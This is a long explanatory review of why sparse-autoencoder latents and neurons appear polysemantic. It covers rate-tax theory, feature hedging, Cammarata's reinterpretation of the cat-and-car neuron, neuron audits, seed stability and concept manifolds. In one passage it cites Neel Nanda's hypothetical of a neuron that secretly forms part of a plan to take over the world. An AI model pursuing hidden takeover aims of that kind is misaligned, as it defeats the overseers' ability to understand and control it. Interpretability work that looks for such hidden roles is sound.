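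A pure dictionary needs a third latent to match the joint code. It then makes no errors, but it has 0.95 latents active on average, compared with 0.56 for the joint code if the joint latent fires only when both concepts are present. Mencattini and colleagues call this kind of increase a rate tax and prove a lower bound on it. They assume that no pure SAE within the rate budget reconstructs as well as the best mixed one, so their proof doesn't show that the tax always exists.

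The inequality compares only two codes. Mencattini and colleagues also consider splitting, where the dictionary has a joint latent for texts with both tournament and sport and another for sport alone. They conclude that splitting can occur in narrow dictionaries as well as wide ones. If two latents may be active, however, splitting can't have a lower error than every pure code, because separate latents for tournament and sport already reconstruct both concepts exactly. It can have a lower error if only one latent may be active at a time.

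The calculation also doesn't show whether a joint latent responds to two separate subjects. In this three-concept case, Mencattini and colleagues define the joint latent as one that fires only when both concepts are present. Such a latent would fire on sports tournaments but not on chess championships or jogging, which would be unsurprising. When only one concept is present, firing and not firing cause the same reconstruction error, so the error can't be used to choose between this latent and one that fires on either concept.

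Real latents can break the tie because their values are not restricted to zero and one. On a text with sport alone, a joint latent can fire at half strength and write half of each concept, which gives an error of 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get by not firing. The latent then responds to either concept on its own. When $p_j$ is 0.30, firing at half strength also lowers the joint code's error from 0.37 to 0.185, below the 0.28 of the separate latents. The theory therefore underestimates mixing here because it only considers zero-or-one mixtures.

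### Joint occurrence and correlation

Mencattini and colleagues argue that joint occurrence causes mixing and that correlation, which *Feature Hedging* emphasises, is at best a proxy for joint occurrence. Their inequality depends on the probabilities themselves, not on how they compare with chance. Suppose tournaments appear in 60% of texts, whether or not the text is about sport. The correlation between sport and tournaments is zero, but the inequality favours joining them in one latent because more than half of the sport texts involve a tournament. If sport instead appears in 10% of texts, and tournaments appear in 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the correlation is about 0.6, but the inequality favours separate latents.

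The example with zero correlation requires a concept that appears in more than half of all texts, but the concepts people hope to find with SAEs are usually much rarer. If tournaments appear in less than half of all texts but in more than half of sport texts, tournaments and sport are positively correlated. So for rare concepts, the inequality favours joining a pair only if the two have a strong positive correlation.

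The disagreement also depends on the assumption that the SAE has no biases. In *Feature Hedging*, when the two concepts were independent, the single latent represented only the first concept, and the SAE's constant vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$, included the second at a strength of 0.2, the probability of that concept occurring.

Without the constant, a pure latent would have an average error of 0.200, while a latent that also included the second concept, at 0.62 of the first one's weight, would have an error of 0.169. Mixing would therefore reduce the error even when the concepts are completely uncorrelated. With the constant, the pure latent's error is 0.160 and mixing no longer helps. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that a linear autoencoder with the best constant effectively works with each concept's deviation from its average, so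 its solution depends on covariance. SAEs aren't linear, but they normally include such a constant, so the correlation account probably describes them better on this point.

The theory also has no place for the negative mixing in *Feature Hedging*, because zero-or-one mixtures can't contain negative amounts.

### How much purity costs in practice

Mencattini and colleagues tested their predictions by training TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and about 0.6 concepts present per example. They varied the number of active latents from 1 to 8 and the weight of a penalty on polysemanticity from 0 to 100, running each setting with seven random seeds. Purer SAEs had higher error with the same number of active latents, and needed more active latents to reach the same error. This tradeoff was worse when a larger share of the examples contained several concepts.

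Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the trade-off seems to extend beyond the conditions of the theorems. But the overlap also makes the result harder to attribute to co-occurrence, because interference between the directions might create a trade-off with purity even without co-occurrence. A heavy penalty might also make an SAE train badly for unrelated reasons.

In the theory of Cui and colleagues, which allows superposition, full recovery also depends on concepts almost never occurring together. Their proof that pure latents are optimal under this condition further assumes that no two concept directions have a positive cosine.

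Evidence from language models suggests that SAEs may sometimes learn purer latents with little loss in reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues removed most absorption at the same L0 and explained only two percentage points less of the variance. The theory predicts a loss, but this one is small for such a large reduction in absorption. However, absorption is only one kind of mixing, and other kinds may not have fallen as much. Mencattini and colleagues can't measure polysemanticity directly in a language model, because the true concepts are unknown, and none of the nine substitute metrics they examined clearly follows their predictions.

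### A theory in which small dictionaries find pure concepts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that even a dictionary that is much too small should contain many pure latents. They compare the problem to inventing a short vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word on most days. But to describe a tree elsewhere, they would have to combine it with another invented word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would take up no more of the vocabulary and would describe a tree alone more briefly. The extra word needed to describe a tree alone corresponds to the right-hand side of the inequality above, which counts texts that contain sport without a tournament.

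Their main theorem considers a dictionary with $m$ latents and fewer latents than concepts. It assumes that the SAE uses the right number of active latents and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The dictionary then recovers every concept whose probability $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $T(m)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all concepts outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The theorem also requires that concepts vary in strength and that each one appears reasonably often without any given other.

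This doesn't contradict Mencattini and colleagues. In the three-concept example, the concept left over is tournament, with a total probability of 0.28, while sport has a probability of 0.33. Unless $C$ is close to 1, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover sport. The guarantee is also modest for large dictionaries. If a concept's probability is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of concepts proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which for 16,384 latents is 128 times an unspecified constant. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share of concepts than the theorem guarantees.

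They also trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. We would expect less overlap between the SAEs if latents depended mainly on which concepts occurred together in a particular collection.

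But two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. A latent that joins two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so it would match a latent for either concept alone. The results are good evidence that SAEs of different sizes find similar directions, but weak evidence that each direction represents a single concept.

### Concepts that seldom appear together

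The inequality can explain why one latent responds to both tournaments and sport, but not why a sports latent would fire on spells, because far fewer than half of the texts about either sport or spells involve the other.

Peng and colleagues describe a real latent that poses the same problem. It comes from an SAE with 4,096 latents and fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They attribute the mixture to correlation, but a text about the robot Optimus Prime presumably rarely discusses magnetic coupling. The word "transform" is an obvious link, but the latent also fires on "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which doesn't contain any form of that word.

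Joint occurrence can still explain this if the concepts are linked through a third one. Suppose that 1% of texts contain the word concept $w$ together with the film franchise $f$, another 1% contain $w$ together with electrical transformers $e$, and no text contains both $f$ and $e$. A latent for $w$ alone leaves an error of 1 on each of these texts, while a latent that points along $2w + f + e$ leaves an error of 0.5. Putting $f$ and $e$ in the same latent therefore reduces the error, although they never appear together. Without a bias or threshold, this latent also fires on a text that contains only $f$, at a third of its value on a text with $w$ and $f$. The effect does not appear in the zero-or-one model, because there a latent that writes all three concepts at full strength makes one mistake on each text, the same as a latent for $w$ alone.

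Peng and colleagues expressed the mixed latent as a combination of latents from their largest SAE, and the result fits this explanation. The combination included latents for the word "transform", the films and electrical transformers. The question about autobots activated the film latent but not the word latent, so the larger SAE had separated the two. The combination also included a latent for the broad idea of change, but many texts that activated that latent did not activate the mixed one. A concept can therefore be part of a latent's decoder direction without reliably activating the latent.

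The mixing may also happen in the language model itself. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which words, out of 10,000 common ones, appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When a network had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, including one for sports. Words that occurred together had overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as language-model training often does. If language models store concepts in this way, the directions for related concepts aren't perpendicular, and a latent that points exactly along one concept may still respond to another. The overlap would then come from the training data through the language model, and changing the SAE would not necessarily remove it.

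Sport and magic could be linked through competition, since fantasy novels also contain contests. The strength of this link depends on how often competition appears with each of them. If one competition text in a thousand involved magic and the rest involved sport, the latent's weight on magic would be only about a two-thousandth of its weight on competition, far too little to make it fire on a spell. This explanation works only if magical contests are a substantial share of the competition texts in the SAE's training data, or if the language model already represents sport and magic in overlapping directions.

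## The view that the latent has one broad meaning and a label too narrow

A latent that fires on both tennis and Quidditch may respond to a single concept, organised competition, under a label that names only the most common kind. The two explanations so far, from the dictionary's settings and from the training data, apply only if the latent mixes concepts.

It would be easy to make a label too narrow, because a label usually rests on a small sample of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. Most organised competition in ordinary text is sport, so the sample may contain only football and tennis even if the latent responds just as well to chess championships and baking contests. "Sports tournaments" would then describe the sample accurately. A Quidditch match has two teams, a score and a cup at stake, so a latent for competition should fire on it, and that response would show that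 the label is too narrow.

Neuroscientists can also give living cells labels that are too narrow. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading. Researchers choose test images by intuition, so they may never show the cell the pattern it responds to most. She and Carlos Ponce instead use generative AI to create images guided by the cells' responses.

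### The cat and car neuron

The best-known case in artificial networks is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In 2020, a group that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described the neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeats that description. The group considered it a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and it became standard evidence for superposition.

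Cammarata withdrew that reading on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also forms a V. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron, 4e:55, also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron doesn't fire on an image of a dobermann's face or one of a snail's shell.

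The neuron's response to the pool table is better evidence for the V-shape reading than its response to the fox. If the neuron only combined a cat detector and a car detector, it might well fire on a fox, which looks like a cat, but we wouldn't expect it to fire on furniture. The V-shape reading explains both the response to furniture and why round objects have the opposite effect.

Still, these individual images don't show how many V shapes fail to activate the neuron. The 2020 description also included cat legs, which are not obviously V-shaped. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, which is a weaker claim. A neuron that fires on any V is a V detector, but one that fires much more strongly on a cat than on a bare V also responds to something else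 about cats.

Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. But he attributes only some of the confusion to poor descriptions. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames partly on weak tools and partly on an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. This part of his argument is closer to the view that SAEs are wrongly tuned, since the problem is fixed by training the network better and a new label would not have helped.

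Older evidence from the same model also supports mixing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the model's early layers and found that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts.

Splitting a neuron into several latents doesn't show whether the neuron has one broad meaning or several separate ones, because an SAE with enough latents can also divide a single broad concept. For example, it might split a V-shape neuron into one latent for pointed faces and another for car fronts, and each would seem to respond to fewer concepts than the neuron.

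### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity has a cause he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. thezvi quotes his example of a language model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, a network would represent unrelated things with the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

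A chain from tournaments to Quidditch, and from Quidditch to spells, could explain why a latent would respond to a spell cast in an empty room. The broad meaning "organised competition" couldn't explain this, because it covers Quidditch but not the spell.

For an SAE, though, "a chain of related meanings" and "a mixture of two concepts" can describe the same direction, and differ only in how the direction came about. Let $t$ and $q$ again be perpendicular directions of length one for competition and wizarding, and suppose that a tournament has the activation $t$, a spell has $q$, and a Quidditch match has $(t+q)/\sqrt{2}$. The match has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two, which have a cosine of zero with each other. A latent that points at the middle of the chain is a mixed latent with equal weights. With a bias of $-0.5$, it has a value of 0.5 on the match and 0.21 on both the tournament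 and the spell.

The link between the texts a latent fires on can also be hard to see. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. If a sports latent fires on text with no visible link to sport, there might likewise be a link that nobody has looked for.

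Cammarata says, "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron." When he is stuck, he asks himself how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. For the tournament latent, this would mean replacing "sports tournaments" with something like "sides trying to beat each other under agreed rules". The answers aren't always broad. One neuron he describes tracks the sense of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one.

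### The audits and their percentages

Cammarata also tried to estimate how many neurons have one meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret 1.7% (about 5,200) of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. He has now examined a random sample of 500 of them with modern AI tools, and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. He also audited Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba.

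| Model and year of audit | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons he could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| | Poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| | Poles not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent language models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers:

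$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input vector, $g$ and $u$ are two learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, and when it is open, the sign of $u \cdot x$ determines the sign of $h$. The neuron then adds $h\,w$ to the model's activations, where $w$ is its output direction, so it pushes them along $w$ on some texts and in the opposite direction on others. Cammarata counts the neuron's positive and negative ends separately.

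A neuron that responds to cricket at one pole and tax law at the other would therefore count as two poles with one meaning each, although a count of whole neurons would class it as mixed. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole, and many of those may still have two meanings in all. The choice between counting poles and counting neurons matters little for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons have no gate and barely go below zero. But the pole is the better unit for comparison with SAE latents, because a latent's value is never negative.

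The step from 1.7% to 90% combines changes in the model, the unit and what counts as success. thezvi also complains that the comparison isn't like for like. The step from 1.7% to 70% is more informative because the model is the same. Sampling error is small, since a random sample of 500 estimates a share of 70% to within about four percentage points. But the 1.7% comes from an early attempt to interpret neurons, while the 70% comes from judging whether a neuron has one *main* meaning, which allows for other, smaller meanings. In the Qwen audit, too, many of the poles with one main job also have smaller, related ones.

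Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary. Head Topics notes that the percentages depend on the thresholds he chose and that the work has not been peer reviewed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in this research. These financial stakes are a reason to want an independent audit, but they are not evidence against the result.

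### How loose a description may be

Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection applies to every figure in the table, because a loose enough description fits any neuron. For example, "things people write about" covers everything that any unit in a language model fires on.

A description should therefore also indicate when a latent does not fire. Suppose that in every 10,000 tokens a latent fires on 25, of which 18 concern sports tournaments, 6 concern Quidditch and 1 concerns a film. The label "entertainment" covers all 25. But if 1,000 tokens concern entertainment, the latent fires on only 2.5% of them, and the label is almost useless for predicting when it fires. "Organised competition" covers 24 of the 25. If 30 tokens fit that description, the latent fires on 80% of them,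 which seems to support the broad reading.

A label that lists separate concepts can fit even better than a broad one. Suppose 20 of those 30 tokens are about sports tournaments, 6 are about Quidditch and 4 are about chess and baking contests. The label "sports tournaments or Quidditch" covers the same 24 firings, and the latent fires on 24 of the 26 tokens that fit the label, or 92%. The list fits better because this latent never fires on chess or baking. If it did, the broad label would fit better, just as the pool table supports a broad reading of the V-shape neuron. Quidditch alone can't decide between the two labels, since both include it.

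This view is harder to defend for the "iy" neuron. Its three meanings share a history, but the obvious way to describe them is to list them. Cammarata accepts this and advises regarding such a neuron as a single unit with a small family of meanings that the network treats as similar. That may be true, but a person has to decide which meanings are similar enough, and people are good at finding links after the fact.

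Nanda also doubts that knowing part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. His example, in the Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The V-shape description could be correct but omit this role. This objection matters less than the first to someone who only wants to know why a latent fires on Quidditch.

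*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. The paper studies each neuron's role in the circuits around it and groups those circuits into "modes". It then tests descriptions in several ways, including whether a description predicts the neuron's firing and whether it helps to produce new inputs that make the neuron fire. A description too loose to exclude anything should do badly on such tests. The paper also includes random directions as a baseline, which guards against a method that finds a neat explanation for any direction.

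Two features of this work leave room for Nanda's objection. First, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which the label "Colorado" doesn't cover. Colorado has tornadoes, and "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Either fact could explain the link, or neither. Second, Tigges and colleagues sparsify neurons by activation strength. If this removes weak activations, it would also remove an overlap like the mixed latent's response of 0.2 to a spell.

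### What a neuron adds to the output

A label based on the texts that activate a unit may miss a meaning that is clear from the unit's effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the tool is John the Ripper, and the neuron contributes "John" to the output in both cases. The neuron's automated label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John.

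Across their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This supports the narrow-label view better than the audits do, because Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. But the figure measures what a neuron adds in a given case, not how many unrelated subjects can make it fire. Also, a name shared by two unrelated people counts only rather weakly as a single meaning.

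The same could be true of a tournament latent. The two on Neuronpedia make words about contests more likely. If one of them fired on a Quidditch match and made only such words more likely, it would have the same effect as on a tennis final, and the narrow-label view would describe it well. The view would be wrong about that latent if it also made "wand" more likely.

### Small circuits of neurons

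If neurons were hopelessly mixed, we might expect a language model to need a great many of them for even a simple task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many it needs to make a verb agree with its subject. A typical input is "The athlete that the managers", which calls for "like", paired with "The athlete that the manager", which calls for "likes". They measured $m$, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the other one, and looked for a small set of units, a circuit $C$, that would preserve this preference when they replaced every other unit's value with its average. Their measure of success is

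$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units averaged out. A perfect circuit scores 1. It should also be complete, so that averaging out the circuit alone brings the same measure down to 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, and the circuits were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the output of a whole layer, which sums the contributions of many neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from layer outputs. A better method for ranking neurons by importance closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

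A small circuit weakens the case for assuming that neurons are too mixed in meaning to be useful, but it doesn't prove that each neuron has only one meaning. Each of the 200 neurons could have other functions in texts that have nothing to do with verbs.

In their second experiment, which bears more directly on labels, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of the 257 neurons with high importance scores, they picked out 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling a group's values up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from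 the capital to the state.

Some of the labels in this circuit look too narrow. The Dallas group includes a neuron described as "primarily Houston", and the group that promotes "Austin" includes one for words ending in "un". The first may respond to large cities in Texas, and the second to a sound, since "Austin" is pronounced roughly as if it ended in "un". Each neuron may also have a separate role that its label omits. The circuit shows that the labels are incomplete, but not which of these explanations is right. Choosing the 23 neurons by hand also favours those with descriptions that make sense.

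### From neurons to latents

All of this evidence concerns a model's own neurons, so applying it to SAE latents is an inference. The inference has some support, because people and language models label latents in much the same way as neurons and are likely to make the same mistakes.

But neurons and latents form for different reasons. A model learns its neurons because they help it predict text or recognise images, and a detector for both cats and cars may be useful for that. An SAE learns its latents because they can reconstruct activations with only a few active at a time. The experiments on hedging and low L0 produced latents that really were mixed, and a better label would not have changed this. Recursive generalization in neurons doesn't rule out these faults in an SAE. If anything, clean neurons would make the SAE a more likely cause of any mixed latent. Arora and colleagues make a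 similar argument and list splitting and absorption among the reasons to prefer neurons.

Peng and colleagues found a latent that responds to transforms, transformers and the Transformers films. A broad label such as "transformation" fails for this latent, although it seems to suit all three, because many texts about change in general don't activate the latent. "Organised competition" would fail in the same way for a tournament latent that didn't respond to chess.

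## The view that there is no fixed list of concepts to find

We can call a latent mixed, or its label too narrow, only if we know what counts as one concept. On the fourth view, that depends only on the choice of dictionary. One dictionary might have a latent for organised competition, another might have separate latents for tennis and Quidditch, and a third might group Quidditch with spells. If all three reconstruct the model's activations about equally well, there may be no fact about which one contains the model's real concepts. The overlap between tournaments and Quidditch would then depend on how a particular dictionary groups them.

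Leask and his co-authors call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

### Splitting in wider dictionaries

A small dictionary might have one latent for sports tournaments that fires on tennis, football and Quidditch, while a wider dictionary might have separate latents for tennis, football and fictional sport, with no general tournament latent. This is called splitting, and it differs from absorption, where the general latent remains but fails to fire on some tournaments. Whether the original latent mixed three concepts or represented a single concept that the wider dictionary divided depends on which dictionary is taken as the standard.

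In a 2023 case that Leask recounts, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for Base64 text became three in a larger dictionary. One was for letters, one for digits and one for Base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard code for English characters. Few people would have listed these as three concepts beforehand.

However, splitting alone doesn't show that there is no fixed list. The list could contain both "tournament" and "tennis", and a small dictionary might only have room for the more general one.

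### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method called stitching, to find out what a larger dictionary adds. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent contributes information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and its reconstruction now includes it twice. The new latent should then replace the latents that already carried the information.

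Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by their largest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 Small, they treated a latent as new if this cosine was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts there had a cosine of about 0.3 with it. On texts where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

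The researchers repeated the process through progressively larger SAEs, up to 12,288 latents. Adding the new latents and swapping the others each reduced the error on average. So larger dictionaries fill gaps in smaller ones and use fewer active latents to describe what the smaller ones already contained.

If there were a fixed list of concepts and small dictionaries held only part of it, we would expect larger ones to fill the gaps. The swapped latents are harder to reconcile with a fixed list, because some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. These seemed to combine several concepts, whereas splitting would give each latent a single parent.

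Leask illustrates this with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A dictionary with a latent for each combination needs nine, but only one fires. Both reconstruct every object. As with absorption, the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary with fewer active latents, although most people would call the six simpler concepts more basic.

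Peng and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this kind of ambiguity. Suppose a dictionary of $M$ directions reproduces every activation exactly, using at most $K$ at a time. If the concepts occur in all combinations and their strengths vary freely, no other dictionary can reproduce every activation with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ active. The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because blue and square always occur at the same strengths. If some objects were faintly blue but perfectly square, a single "blue square" direction couldn't reproduce them all.

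The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the strengths of concepts in a language model vary independently. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve, so the benefit of a combined latent may still outweigh the small error it causes.

### Latents made from other latents

To test whether latents break down into smaller parts, Leask also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, treating each direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

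A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, words starting with R, and activities in general. A Quidditch latent might similarly break down into meta-latents for sport and magic, and it would then be unclear whether it stood for one concept or two.

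To test whether such breakdowns make sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

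The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes rugby from other sports may be in the unexplained part. A concept can also have parts. A model could store what Einstein shares with other scientists and still have a separate direction for Einstein.

Peng and colleagues think such combinations appear because an SAE has too few latents or may use too few at once. They compared 22 latents for words with particular beginnings, such as "ap". If these latents all shared a part for the letter "a", their directions should be similar. The median cosine between pairs was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents but only 0.008 in one with 131,072, which suggests that the larger SAE had separated out the shared part. The larger SAE also had twice as many latents active at once, so the total number of latents may not be the only cause.

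### Dictionaries that start from different random numbers

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. If there were a fixed list of concepts and SAEs reliably found it, changing the seed shouldn't change which concepts an SAE finds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different random seeds. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

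Only 42% of the latents in an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M were shared with another SAE. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words.

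Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. Finding similar latents in two of these SAEs is therefore weaker evidence that the latents represent something in the model than it would be if the seeds differed. Latent 14344, the tournament latent, comes from this collection, and an SAE with a different seed might have no latent similar to it.

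Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less pessimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often a latent from one had a counterpart in the others. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. The test was slightly more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions.

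Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. The unstable latents also responded more often to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. A general sport latent would probably be among the stable ones, though these results don't show it directly.

Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. All three SAEs in this table have 16,384 latents and a similar number active per token.

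| Type of SAE | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| TopK | 52% | 10% | 89% |

Both studies found less agreement when they allowed TopK SAEs to use more active latents, so a shortage of active latents does not explain the disagreement. Longer training increased agreement up to a point, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

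SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree even when there is a fixed list of concepts to find. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 100 true concepts, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. The latents for those 20 recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time, while nearly all the others recurred almost every time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently. The unstable latents in GPT-2 may have a similar cause, since those from different seeds occupied similar regions of activation space.

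Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that each latent represents a single concept, either, because SAEs trained with the same loss on the same data could all learn the same mixture of sport and wizarding.

### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colours along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds, with neighbouring values close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output changed smoothly, so the arrangement seems to affect what the model does.

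A circle shows why this is a problem for a list of directions. Suppose the months lie evenly around a circle of radius one, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. If it has $k$ latents with evenly spaced directions, a point at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest one has a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. The average error around the circle is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{k}.$$

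The average error is 0.18 for four latents, 0.02 for twelve and 0.006 for twenty-four. Adding latents always reduces the error, so there is no number at which the SAE has found all the concepts. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so the boundaries between latents are arbitrary. If two latents can fire at once, four can reconstruct the whole circle exactly, but none of them represents a month.

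Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The result fell between these two cases, with the SAEs spreading each curve over many partly redundant latents. Among the latents for years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example that looks more like the Quidditch problem. Goodfire found a region of activation space where words are arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire lists 23 SAE latents that reconstruct this region. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history, the sides of triangles, and "Horde" in gaming or fantasy contexts. A reader would probably not guess from these labels alone that the latents had anything in common.

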